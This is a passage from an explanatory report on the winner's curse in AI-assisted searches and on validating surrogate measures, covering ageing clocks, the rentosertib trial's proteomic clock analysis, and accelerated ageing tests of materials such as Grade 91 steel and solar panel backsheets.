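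Two bioinformaticians each checked 100 randomly chosen analyses against eight criteria. They set aside 101 of their 1,600 judgements because of problems in the original data, and found 11 errors in the remaining 1,499, an accuracy of 99.3%. In four cases the agent hadn't clearly identified the treated and control groups, in four it described a statistical test that the checkers didn't recognise, and in three it only compared old animals with young ones. Because each analysis had to meet eight criteria, perhaps 5% to 10% of the analyses contain an error. The audit checked only whether the agent did the analyses properly, not whether the interventions slow ageing.

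The clock readings may also have the heavy tails that make a search dangerous. Ying and colleagues removed 619 comparisons with extreme effects or p-values, about 1.4% of the initial set. If the effects followed a bell curve, almost none would fall beyond the cut-off they used. Some of the 619 were probably data errors, but errors can also rank near the top in a search.

The researchers checked their results against DrugAge, a database of lifespan experiments. Only 5 of their 279 high-confidence drugs were in it, and the direction of the effect matched for all five. If each drug had an even chance of matching, all five would match about 3% of the time. The check also isn't fully independent, because the mortality clock's training data included animals given treatments that change lifespan.

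The researchers then gave ouabain to 20-month-old male mice for three months. The main measure was a frailty index based on signs such as tremor and coat condition, with 15 or 16 mice in each group. Frailty increased in the control mice but not in the treated ones. In groups of four or five, the treated mice's hearts pumped more blood, and their immune cells looked less inflamed in one of the two brain regions examined. The heart result is weak evidence about ageing, because drugs of ouabain's type are known to strengthen the heartbeat. The researchers didn't measure lifespan.

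The frailty result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the other interventions. The system flagged ouabain using data from a 2019 study that had already reported benefits in old mice, so ouabain was more likely to work than most of the list before the search began. One success also can't show how many of the other 500 would work.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

One safeguard is to keep a measure hidden from the search, so that the search can't select for errors in it. Hu and Tang (2026) tested this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* with language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 hidden questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the improvement on 64 hidden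 questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

For compound X, the hidden measure could be walking speed after a year. Because the search can't use that measure, it may miss good compounds. Researchers also can't keep reusing it. If they discard X because of its walking-speed result and test other compounds until one passes, they have made walking speed a target as well.

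A second measure can also filter the leading candidates. Shoichet's group rescored its docking hits with a different program and flagged those whose two scores disagreed. Of 128 previously untested high-scoring molecules, none of the 39 flagged ones worked in the laboratory, compared with 51 of the 89 others. But filtering can also remove good molecules. In earlier searches against nine other targets, the same method would have discarded one potent molecule for each of three targets. Another program wrongly flagged nine working molecules among the 128. A third flagged 37 of those 39 failures and no confirmed hits, but it needs much more computing power.

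A second measure is mainly useful for catching candidates that score misleadingly well on the first. It helps less with ordinary regression to the mean. Suppose another blood test also has a correlation of 0.3 with mortality, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If X scores one standard deviation above average on the second test, its expected benefit rises from 0.91 to 1.11 and its chance of being harmful falls from 17% to 11%.

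A second measure can't expose the first one's mistakes if it makes the same ones. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated matching refugees to cities where they would find work. In the simulation, no method could beat random assignment, yet the usual way of evaluating such methods showed gains of around 60%. They also prove that training a second model on separate data doesn't reliably fix the problem, because both models can be biased. Two ageing clocks may also share biases, so a physical test or a count of deaths is a better check than another clock.

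Anyone who reports a winning candidate should also disclose how many candidates the search considered. Hu and Tang give a formula for how much measurement noise inflates the winner's score on average:

overstatement = share of variance due to noise × standard deviation of scores × expected highest draw

If half the variance in surrogate scores is noise and their standard deviation is 1, the top score among 5 candidates is overstated by about 0.58 on average, and the top score among 500 by about 1.52. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many candidates were considered. Disclosing that number takes little effort, though a company may not want competitors to know what it tried. The number can also be hard to define, since an AI system that reads thousands of papers may dismiss many compounds without recording them.

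Finally, researchers can test a random sample of candidates as well as the top ones. If they tested a random 20 of ClockBase Agent's 500 interventions and none lengthened the lives of mice, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 14% of the 500 work. Also testing some interventions that the system didn't flag would show whether the clock had helped. Random testing is expensive because much of the money goes to candidates that nobody expects to work, and each one needs a three-year lifespan experiment. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. In the docking study of 1,521 molecules, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests.

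## Ageing: what biological clocks can and cannot show

Researchers who want an early measure of whether a drug lengthens life usually choose an ageing clock, like the one ClockBase Agent used to rank its interventions. A reading requires one blood sample, and a treatment can change it within weeks.

As a rule of thumb, adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so the 15% lower death rate claimed for compound X is what we would expect in people about 1.9 years younger. If lowering a clock reading by a year reduced the death rate as much as being a year younger does, X would have to lower the reading by about two years, but nobody knows whether the two effects are equal.

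### How developers train a clock

Most clocks use DNA methylation, chemical tags that cells attach to DNA at particular sites. The amount of tagging at many sites changes with age. Clocks of this kind are called epigenetic clocks, while proteomic clocks use the levels of proteins in the blood. In both cases, the developers collect samples from hundreds or thousands of people, choose something to predict, and have a program find the weights in a formula:

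reading = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Each m is the methylation at one site, or the level of one protein. The program penalises large weights, so most weights end up at zero. *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan*, which describes the PhenoAge clock, started with 20,169 sites and kept 513.

The first clocks were trained to predict calendar age. One of them, the Horvath clock, uses 353 sites and works on dozens of tissues. Training on calendar age favours sites that change at the same rate in everyone, sick or healthy. A perfect clock of this kind would give everyone's exact age and contain no information about their health, so there is little reason to expect a treatment to change its reading.

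Later clocks predict mortality. PhenoAge estimates a risk score calculated from age and nine blood measurements. GrimAge combines age and sex with methylation-based estimates of seven blood proteins and of how much a person has smoked. A treatment that changes any of these estimates will change the GrimAge reading, even if it affects nothing else.

DunedinPACE is a biological clock that predicts how fast a person is ageing. Its developers repeatedly measured the heart, kidneys, lungs and other organs of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s, and trained the clock on how fast each person declined. The participants were all the same age, and the study has followed them only to midlife. *An epigenetic speedometer to measure Pace of Aging* (Marella, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a similar clock built from a different population.

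Clocks also differ in how noisy they are. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports that retesting the same person on the older epigenetic clocks can shift the reading by 0.9 to 2.4 years. Retrained versions that pool information from about 78,000 sites cut this to between 0.3 and 0.8 years. Proteomic clocks are also more sensitive to diet and environment, which affect protein levels, according to *The Evolving Landscape of Clinical Aging Clocks*. A two-year drop in someone's reading after a month on a supplement may therefore be only noise.

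### Three different claims

People who say that a clock "works" may mean any of three things:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People with higher readings die sooner | Blood samples from many people, and a record of who died | Strong, from large groups in several countries |
| A treatment lowers the reading | Trials with blood samples before and after treatment | Moderate, mostly from small studies |
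| Treatments that lower the reading lengthen life | Many trials that measured both the reading and deaths | Almost none in people |

Higher readings on biological clocks are associated with earlier death. In *Analysis of Epigenetic Age Acceleration and Healthy Longevity Among Older US Women*, women with higher readings for their age on any of four epigenetic clocks had lower odds of reaching 90 with their mobility intact. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases* reports that in two European cohorts, older readings on proteomic clocks were associated with more heart disease, dementia, cancer and death. But adding proteomic age improved the prediction of mortality only slightly. *Associations of proteomic age with mortality and incident chronic diseases* cautions that the stability of individual readings needs more work.

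A trial measures how a clock's reading changes, so it matters whether changes predict survival too. Kuo, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, found that they do in a group of Italians. This is closer to the evidence a trial needs, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to a treatment. An illness could both make someone's reading climb quickly and kill them. CD4 counts predicted AIDS just as reliably but were a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

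### The response to treatment

Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues published the largest comparison of how clocks respond to treatment, *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They calculated 16 epigenetic clocks in the same way for 51 studies, with 3,128 blood samples in all. The treatments included diets, supplements, metformin, semaglutide and hyperbaric oxygen. Nineteen treatments significantly lowered the average reading across the 16 clocks, and five raised it. After correction for the number of tests, those figures fell to 13 and three.

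Clocks trained on mortality or pace of ageing responded most. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one, while the older clocks trained on calendar age rose or fell in a few studies with no clear pattern. Most responses were small. The newer version of GrimAge fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, or about five months by the researchers' conversion. By the rule of thumb, being five months younger corresponds to a death rate about 3.5% lower.

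The response also differed between ill and healthy people. In the ten studies of people with a disease, a low-noise version of PhenoAge fell by 0.32 standard deviations, or about a year and a half. In the 41 studies of healthy people, no clock's average response remained significant after correction. This is a problem for compound X, which is meant for people who are mostly well. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that ill people have more room to improve. It may also be that patients often join a trial when their illness is at its worst and would have improved anyway. The main analysis can't rule this out, because it compared treated people with their own earlier readings instead of with a placebo group.

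Sehgal and colleagues put most trust in treatments that lowered several similar clocks by similar amounts, and did so again in a second study. Two Mediterranean diets met this standard. So did anti-TNF drugs, which block an inflammatory protein, in patients with arthritis or bowel disease. But the newer GrimAge was trained partly on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, so we would expect an anti-inflammatory drug to lower it whether or not ageing slows. Five studies of senolytics, which are meant to kill senescent cells, gave conflicting results. (Several of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, which runs commercial methylation tests and supplied some of the data.)

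With so many clocks available, the reading on one may fall by chance. Borrus and colleagues took three studies in which a single clock's reading had fallen and calculated 11 other clocks for each. None of the extra readings fell significantly in any of the three studies. In one, a study of folic acid and vitamin B12, ten of the 11 rose. Borrus and colleagues recommend reporting several clocks and their average, and giving more weight to low-noise clocks and to those trained on mortality or the pace of ageing.

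Agreement between clocks can still be misleading. Borrus and colleagues also tested 30 people, average age 78, before and one day after major surgery, and at least four of the 12 clocks rose significantly. A rise makes some sense because surgery increases the risk of death, but people don't age by years in a day. About 77% of the typical rise disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the mix of white blood cells in the samples.

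The best-known randomised evidence comes from CALERIE, a trial of calorie restriction in 220 adults aged 21 to 50 who were not obese. One group aimed to eat 25% fewer calories for two years and managed about 12%, while the other ate as usual. Waziry and colleagues (2023) analysed stored blood and found that DunedinPACE slowed by 2% to 3% in the restricted group, but PhenoAge and GrimAge did not change significantly. DunedinPACE may be more sensitive than the other two, or it may respond to a specific effect of eating less.

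Taken literally, ageing 2% to 3% more slowly for two years means two to three weeks less ageing. The researchers noted that in other studies, a difference of this size is associated with 10% to 15% lower mortality. Those studies compared people whose pace of ageing differed for other reasons, so they support only the first claim in the table. CALERIE couldn't test the third claim, because healthy people under 50 rarely die within two years.

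Many treatments seem able to lower a reading. *Turning back time*, a review of the newer clocks, lists plant-rich diets, endurance exercise, a statin, multivitamins, umbilical cord plasma and ketamine infusions. This limits how much a lower reading can prove about compound X. Probably almost none of the 51 treatments would cut deaths by 10% in people in their sixties, yet between 25% and 37% of them lowered the readings, depending on the correction. If so, the likelihood ratio would be at most 2.7 to 3.9, even if a drug that met the claim always lowered the readings. A ratio in that range would raise the claim's probability from 2% to between 5% and 7%. The ratio would be lower still if an AI system had picked X for its effect on a clock.

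### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which progressively scars the lungs. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK. Garth (2026) reports in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that the company's AI platform selected TNIK as a target because of its role in both fibrosis and ageing.

In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly checked safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that forced vital capacity rose by 98.4 ml among patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml among those on placebo.

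Insilico then measured 2,841 proteins in blood from 42 of the patients at the start and after two, four and twelve weeks. All six proteomic clocks it tried gave younger readings in the treated groups. The largest effect came at week four in patients on 30 mg twice a day. On the clocks trained on calendar age, their readings were 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected. If this were a real reduction in biological age, the rule of thumb would predict a 21% to 26% lower death rate. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's co-chief executive, talked to The Next Web about the value of adding three years to everyone's life.

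The paper itself, *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, makes a much weaker claim, largely because of its reviewers. *Nature Biotechnology* published their comments and the company's replies alongside the paper.

One reviewer's main objection was that the younger readings could reflect relief from disease. Many of the proteins that differ between young and old people also differ between sick and healthy people of the same age. IPF is accompanied by inflammation throughout the body, so a drug that treats IPF should make the readings younger even if it has no effect on ageing. Insilico answered that changes in lung capacity were only weakly correlated with changes in the readings. The reviewer replied that a patient's inflammation could improve while lung capacity stayed the same.

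Insilico had also argued that rentosertib affected many more clock proteins than known markers of fibrosis. The reviewer called this circular, because clocks are built from proteins that change with age, and many of those also change with health. The company agreed and removed the analysis. It kept a comparison of the drug's effects with normal age-related changes in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The effects tended to oppose those changes, but the company accepted that the data cannot distinguish slower ageing from the effects of treating the disease.

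Reviewers also worried about which patients supplied the blood. The 42 had all completed the trial, given their exact age and consented to the protein research. An early reply said that people who stopped because of severe side effects had been left out. Insilico later called this imprecise, reported that six of the 42 had experienced severe side effects, and found the same pattern without those six. That check doesn't account for the patients who dropped out. Seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver toxicity. When people drop out for reasons connected with the drug, randomisation no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are comparable.

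By week 12, many of the clock readings had moved back towards their starting values. A reviewer asked why a drug that changed the biology of ageing would not have a lasting or growing effect. Insilico replied that only 5% to 9% of the protein changes were temporary, and that clocks trained on slow changes in a population may respond differently to a drug. That may be right, but it is a poor defence of the clocks, because if the proteins stayed changed while the readings went back, the readings were a bad summary of what the drug did.

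The best dose for the lungs was 60 mg once a day, but the clocks responded most consistently to 30 mg twice a day, the same daily total. Insilico first took this as a sign that the drug acts on ageing separately from fibrosis, perhaps because two smaller doses keep its level in the blood steadier. A reviewer pointed out that nobody had predicted the difference and that noise could produce the same pattern. The evidence for a difference is weak. Of the 18 comparisons with placebo for each dose, nine were significant for 30 mg twice a day and seven for 60 mg once a day, and each group had only 9 to 11 patients.

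The reviewers eventually accepted the paper, and one of them noted that the company had answered "mainly by backtracking on their claims". Another reviewer, more favourable from the start, argued that a biomarker doesn't have to cause ageing to be useful, as long as it is reproducible and predicts outcomes that matter. This standard is reasonable, but no clock has yet met it for the effects of treatment.

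Rentosertib entered Phase 3 in July 2026, and that trial should show whether it helps the lungs. Testing its effect on ageing would require a trial in people without IPF. A quicker check would be to calculate the same clocks for patients taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two older IPF drugs. If those drugs also lower the readings, treating the disease is probably enough to explain the result. Insilico looked for comparable data but found none.

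### How independent are six clocks?

Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told The Next Web that the agreement between the clocks convinced him more than the size of the effect, because "these models share neither their features nor their training data". But a reviewer had written that the clocks share many input proteins and were trained on similar outcomes. Insilico told the reviewers that most pairs of clocks gave highly correlated predictions. All six clocks used the same patients' blood samples, measured with the same technology.

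If a drug did nothing and six clocks were independent, all six would give younger readings by chance about 1.6% of the time. Borrus and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between changes in low-noise epigenetic clocks. If changes in the six clocks had that correlation and followed bell curves, all six would give younger readings by chance about 18% of the time.

Luck is still a poor explanation for the rentosertib result. Six clocks, three doses and three time points make 54 comparisons, and 21 of them were significant. When a reviewer asked how many to expect if the drug did nothing, Insilico repeatedly shuffled the patients between groups and got an average of 0.15. This is a fair test because shuffling whole patients preserves the correlations between clocks. An average of 0.15 means that at most 0.15/21, or 0.7%, of the shuffles produced 21 or more significant comparisons.

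The drug almost certainly changed the patients' blood proteins, but the number of years is probably exaggerated, because in such small groups an effect has to look large to be statistically significant. The six proteomic clocks can't show why the proteins changed, since the protein changes in a recovering patient would shift all six.

### Twelve indicators from slow-ageing mice

Most clocks are built from data on untreated people or animals of different ages. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, published in September 2026, starts instead from diets, drugs and mutations already known to lengthen the lives of mice, and looks for traits that all these kinds of slow-ageing mice share. These traits, called ageing rate indicators, are meant to measure how fast an animal is ageing, whereas most clocks estimate how far it has already aged.

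Studies of ten kinds of slow-ageing mice found shared changes in tissues such as fat, muscle, liver and brain, even though treatments that slow ageing act on different targets and the changes they cause in gene activity overlap only a little. The researchers now propose twelve candidate indicators, according to *衰老的速度能测出来吗？* (2026), a webinar notice on the Chinese science news site 科学网.

A related study, *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity interventions converge on ergothioneine*, looked at metabolites, the small molecules involved in the body's chemistry. From the age of four months, male mice got either one of four life-extending drugs or 40% less food. Eight months later, before any difference in survival had appeared, the researchers measured metabolites in seven tissues. They trained models on four of the treatments and tested them on the fifth (Afshar, 2026, *Scientists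 find ways to extend mice’s lives*). This is a good design because a surrogate for a new drug has to work on treatments that weren't used to build it.

In both lines of work, unlike with human clocks, researchers can test the third claim directly because they know how long mice live on each treatment. The results so far come mostly from treatments that lengthened life, but an indicator also has to stay unchanged when a treatment fails. The Interventions Testing Program has many failed treatments on which to test this, including resveratrol and curcumin. Canagliflozin would be an especially good test because it lengthens the lives of male mice but not females. An indicator that changed equally in both sexes would be responding to the drug rather than to slower ageing.

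Biological clocks trained on age can respond inconsistently to treatments that lengthen life. *Proteomic clocks reveal organ-specific signatures of aging in mice* describes protein clocks for eight mouse organs that did so, even though they tracked age in separate groups of mice.

The next steps for the twelve indicators are to repeat the findings in other laboratories and mouse strains and to develop versions that need only blood plasma. The indicators would then have to be validated separately in dogs, monkeys and eventually people, however well they worked in mice.

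### What would validate a clock

Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* argues that the only way to trust a clock for a new treatment is to calibrate it with slow lifespan studies of that treatment, "which defeats the purpose". This is right for a drug with an entirely new mechanism. But a clock that correctly predicted deaths across many different treatments would deserve some trust for the next one, and researchers have already finished many of the slow studies needed to test this.

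The quickest test would use stored blood from those trials. Torcetrapib and intensive glucose lowering raised deaths, while simvastatin and empagliflozin cut them. If the organisers kept suitable samples from before treatment and a year into it, researchers could calculate biological ages within months. A useful clock should give older ages for people on torcetrapib and younger ages for people on empagliflozin. The researchers should not know which trial is which, and they should publish their predictions before anyone reveals the results.

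Such a test doesn't need many samples from each trial. If repeated readings in the same person have a correlation of r, and the treatment changes the reading by d standard deviations, then with the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power:

people per group = 31.4 × (1 − r) / d²

For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, or about a year, this gives about 200 people per group when r is 0.75 and about 390 when r is 0.5. Counting deaths required 18,000 people in the earlier example, which is why clocks are so attractive. Finding enough trials with usable blood samples is harder. Many trials kept plasma but not the cells needed to measure methylation, proteins can break down in storage, and some participants never agreed to this kind of research.

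Any new large trial that counts deaths could help fill some of the gaps by also taking blood at the start and after a year, at little extra cost. The trials should cover several kinds of treatment, because a clock tested only on anti-inflammatory drugs might just be measuring inflammation. Researchers can check for this by leaving out one class of drug at a time and using the others to predict its effect on deaths. With enough trials, they could also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest fall in a clock reading that predicts a real benefit. Sehgal and colleagues point out that nobody has yet established how large a change in an epigenetic clock matters to a patient.

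### TAME, PROSPR and the regulators

The most discussed trial in ageing research is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). It would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes, and follow them for about six years. The main outcome would combine death with major age-related diseases such as heart attack, stroke, cancer and dementia. The organisers discussed the design with the FDA in 2015 and were still trying to raise the money ten years later. Metformin is off patent, so no company has much reason to pay for the trial.

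TAME would also be a good test of clocks. Metformin lowered readings on several of the better clocks in the 51-study comparison. If it did not delay disease or death in TAME, that would be strong evidence against using those clocks as surrogates. If it did, that would support using them, but the support would come from one test of one kind of drug.

The US health research agency ARPA-H's PROSPR programme (Proactive Solutions for Prolonging Resilience) aims to shorten such trials to between one and three years. It supports the search for early measures that predict how well people will keep their physical and mental abilities, and trials of treatments that might preserve those abilities. People usually lose abilities years before they die, so researchers can validate a predictor of that loss sooner than a predictor of death. The programme has not yet produced a validated surrogate.

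The Next Web notes that no medicines regulator licenses a drug because it changes proteomic age. The FDA's public list of surrogate endpoints doesn't include an ageing clock, so a company that wants approval for an ageing drug has to show an effect on a disease, survival or people's ability to function.

The FDA's veterinary centre has gone further for dogs, accepting in 2023 and 2025 that two drugs from the company Loyal had a "reasonable expectation" of lengthening dogs' lives. This is one of the requirements for conditional approval. Loyal still has to show that the drugs work before it can get full approval, and it has enrolled more than 1,000 older dogs in a trial of one of them. Older dogs have only a few years left, so blood samples from a trial like this could show whether dogs' clock readings predict a drug's effect on lifespan long before a trial in people could.

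## Materials: predicting long service lives from short tests

Materials are easier to test than drugs in that engineers can destroy as many samples as they like. They can make a hundred near-identical samples of a new roof coating, heat them until they fail and cut them open to find out why. To check a claim that the coating will last thirty years without waiting that long, they run short tests under harsher conditions, called accelerated ageing tests, and calculate from the results how long the material should last in normal use.

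Short tests under harsher conditions can predict a material's service life only if those conditions speed up the same process that ends its life in normal use, as a forum answer from the statistics software company JMP points out. Warmth helps a fertile egg hatch, for example, but boiling the egg kills the embryo instead of speeding up its development.

### The Arrhenius equation

Escobar and Meeker (2007) review the models that engineers use for tests with heat, voltage, light and other stresses. The most common one for heat is the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with temperature. It gives the acceleration factor, the ratio of lifetime in normal use to lifetime in the test:

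acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy that molecules need to react. The higher it is, the more heat speeds up the reaction.

For a test at 85°C and normal use at 25°C, the difference between the two fractions is 0.000562, and dividing by k gives 6.52. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is exp(0.7 × 6.52), or 96. A 1,000-hour test, about six weeks, is equivalent to 96,000 hours of normal use, or 11 years. If the activation energy is 0.5 eV, the factor is 26 and the same test is equivalent to 3 years.

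Once the two temperatures are set, the activation energy alone determines the acceleration factor, as ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* notes. It varies a lot between processes. In worked examples by Maghsoodloo, it is 0.19 eV in one case and 0.90 eV for the voids that weaken a bond between two metals. A lifetime estimated from a test at one temperature is therefore little more reliable than the activation energy assumed.

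Engineers can measure the activation energy by testing at two or more temperatures. If the coating lasts 1,000 hours at 85°C, an activation energy of 0.7 eV implies a lifetime of about 3,800 hours at 65°C, and 0.5 eV implies about 2,600 hours. But 25°C is far below the tested temperatures, so extrapolating to it magnifies small errors. If the estimated lifetime at 65°C is 20% too long, the predicted lifetime at 25°C will be 86% too long.

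### When heat hides the real cause of failure

Meeker and Escobar (1998) warn in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that this kind of extrapolation has many dangers. One of the worst is that heat can hide the process that would cause failure in normal use. In the invented example below, two processes can destroy a coating, and it fails when the first one finishes.

| Temperature | Process A (1.0 eV) | Process B (0.3 eV) |
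|---|---|---|
| 85°C | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 65°C | 6,800 hours | 8,900 hours |
| 45°C | 59,000 hours | 17,000 hours |
| 25°C | 77 years | 4 years |

Tests at 85°C and 65°C would mostly measure process A and predict a lifetime of 77 years, but the coating would fail after four years. If several processes compete and each follows the Arrhenius equation, extrapolating from hotter tests in this way always overestimates the lifetime, because the processes the tests miss are the ones that heat speeds up least.

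A common check is to plot lifetime against stress on a suitable scale and see whether the points fall on a straight line. Ellistat's *accelerated testing*, a software guide, advises leaving out any stress level that falls off the line, since the material probably failed in a different way there. This is sensible but wouldn't help here, because the results at 85°C and 65°C would fit process A very well. At 65°C, though, the lifetimes under the two processes are close enough that process B would probably destroy a few samples before process A did. Engineers could notice this by examining the failed samples, but probably not from the failure times alone.

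### Solar panels that passed and then cracked

The backsheet is the plastic layer on the back of a solar panel that keeps moisture out and insulates the wiring. Between about 2010 and 2013, manufacturers sold roughly 12 gigawatts of panels with a backsheet made of three layers of polyamide (nylon). The panels had passed the standard certification tests, and panels of this kind usually came with 25-year warranties. Many of the backsheets cracked within about four to seven years. Cracks can let water in and expose people to live parts.

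The certification tests included 1,000 hours in the dark at 85°C and 85% humidity, 200 cycles between −40°C and 85°C, and a small dose of ultraviolet light, equal to a few months outdoors. In use, ultraviolet light makes the polyamide brittle while daily heating and cooling strains it, and acid released by the layer next to it may add to the damage. The tests never combined these stresses for long enough to produce the cracks.

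*Advancing reliability assessments of photovoltaic modules and materials using combined-accelerated stress testing* (Owen-Bellini, Hacke and colleagues, 2021) later described a single test that combined light, heat, humidity and mechanical load and reproduced cracks like those in the field. Part of the mistake had been to treat the certificate as good evidence of a 25-year life, when its tests were meant to catch designs that fail early.

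### Creep and the Larson–Miller parameter

Metal under a steady load at high temperature slowly stretches and eventually breaks, a process called creep. Pipes in a power station may carry steam at 600°C for decades, so their designers need to know what stress the steel can survive for 100,000 hours (11 years) or more. To estimate this from shorter tests, engineers often combine temperature and time into one number, the Larson–Miller parameter:

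P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time in hours until the sample breaks, and C is a constant for the material, often about 20. Samples under the same stress should have the same P at any temperature, so a short test at a high temperature can predict the result of a long one at a lower temperature.

The predicted life depends heavily on the constant C. Suppose a steel sample breaks after 10,000 hours at 650°C. Under the same stress at 600°C, its predicted life is about 29 years if C is 20.5 and 118 years if C is 31.2. Both values come from measurements on the same type of steel, Grade 91.

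Standards bodies limit how far engineers may extrapolate. The usual European limit is about three times the length of the longest adequate tests, so a value for 100,000 hours needs tests of at least 33,000 hours, or nearly four years. Standards mark values beyond that limit as extended extrapolations.

The European Creep Collaborative Committee (ECCC) also asks for a kind of hindcast, in which analysts repeat the calculation after removing half of the results from the longer tests. The predicted long-term strength should change by less than 10%. ECCC's *The Post Assessment Tests (PATs)* recommends more than one assessment of the same data, since different methods can give different answers.

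### Grade 91 steel

Grade 91 steel contains about 9% chromium and is common in modern power stations. *Verification of Allowable Stresses in ASME Section III, Subsection NH* (Swindeman, Swindeman and colleagues, 2007) reports that the 1982 application to use it under US boiler and pressure vessel rules relied on just over 80 rupture tests, the longest lasting about 20,000 hours. Predicting the steel's strength at 100,000 hours meant extrapolating to five times the length of the longest test.

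In 1995 the European Creep Collaborative Committee put the average stress that Grade 91 steel could survive for 100,000 hours at 600°C at 94 megapascals. Longer tests later gave lower figures. *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91* (Cipolla and Gabrel) analysed the data available by 2005. The newest figures are from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science. Its *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe* (Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 11 commercial batches.

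| Assessment | Length of the tests | Strength at 600°C for 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| ECCC, 1995 | Mostly under 50,000 hours | 94 MPa |
| Cipolla and Gabrel, preferred methods | Up to 113,000 hours to rupture | 84 to 86 MPa |
| Kimura and colleagues, all data together | Up to about 100,000 hours | 83 to 87 MPa |
| Kimura and colleagues, low stresses analysed separately | Up to about 100,000 hours | 78 MPa |

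The fall from 94 to 85 MPa matters because a small change in stress makes a large difference to lifetime. On one of Cipolla and Gabrel's fitted curves, steel held at 94 MPa breaks after about 50,000 hours, half the lifetime predicted in 1995. On the curve that Kimura and colleagues prefer, it breaks after about 41,000 hours.

The short tests missed slow changes inside the steel. Grade 91 gets much of its strength from fine particles that hold its internal structure in place. Over years at high temperature, the particles grow coarser and fewer, and the structure around them softens. A compound called the Z-phase may also form and weaken the steel, though researchers still disagree about which change matters most. Engineers have to load a sample heavily to break it quickly, so it breaks before these changes have much effect.

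Kimura and colleagues therefore analyse heavily and lightly loaded samples separately, with the boundary at half the yield stress. The best value of C was 31.2 for heavy loads and 20.5 for light ones. In the earlier example, which uses these two constants, applying the heavy-load value to a lightly loaded pipe would give a predicted life of 118 years instead of 29.

More data alone didn't correct the error. When Cipolla and Gabrel fitted the Larson–Miller equation to the larger 2005 dataset, it still gave 94 MPa at 600°C, which they call a "dangerous" overestimation. Two other equations, fitted separately by two research centres, gave 84 and 86 MPa.

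The steel's composition can also have effects that show up only in long tests. *Effects of Chemical Composition and Heat Treatment on Creep Properties* describes tests of up to about 50,000 hours at 650°C, in which a high chromium content weakened Grade 91 only in the long run. An AI system that optimised the composition using short tests would have had no reason to avoid high chromium.

*Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* (Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura, 2025) reports steam leaks at welded joints after about 65,000 hours in Grade 91 pipes and 33,000 hours in pipes made of a related steel. It attributes such failures mainly to long-term strength being lower than assumed. Japanese organisations have re-evaluated these steels about every five years since 2005 and repeatedly lowered the permitted stresses. *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation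 of Base Metal* describes a further re-evaluation, prompted by doubts about the curves that Japan adopted for pipe steel in 2015.

Safety margins limited the harm from this error. One US rule limits the design stress to 67% or less of the average rupture stress. Two thirds of the old 94 MPa figure is 63 MPa, and plain Grade 91 lasts about 270,000 hours on average at that stress, according to the newer Japanese curve. The margin was therefore large enough to cover the error for typical plain steel. It gave less protection to welded joints, which tend to crack in the zone heated by welding, and to weak batches, since lifetimes vary about tenfold between batches.

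Heat may be a safer way to speed up creep tests than extra load. Yaguchi and colleagues took welded pipes that had spent about 117,000 hours in service and tested samples at 600°C to 700°C, in some cases under a stress close to that in the power station. The logarithm of lifetime was nearly linear in the inverse of temperature, and the Larson-Miller constant C was between 16 and 21 for the welds. This supports extrapolating over a modest temperature range at a realistic load.

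But a straight line doesn't prove that every sample failed in the same way. In one weld from the same experiment, samples under 40 MPa broke beside the weld at 675°C and below but in the weld metal at 700°C, and all the points still lay close to the line. Yaguchi and colleagues don't know why the location changed.

### Perovskite solar cells

Perovskite solar cells use light-absorbing crystals that are cheap to make. Barletta, Ternes and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Perovskite Solar Cell Degradation via Machine Learning*, give the cells' record efficiency as over 27%, up from 3.8% in 2009. Durability is the main obstacle. Studies typically report stable operation for about 1,000 hours, and some for several thousand, whereas silicon panels have a track record of about three decades. The usual measure of lifetime is T80, the time until efficiency falls to 80% of its starting value.

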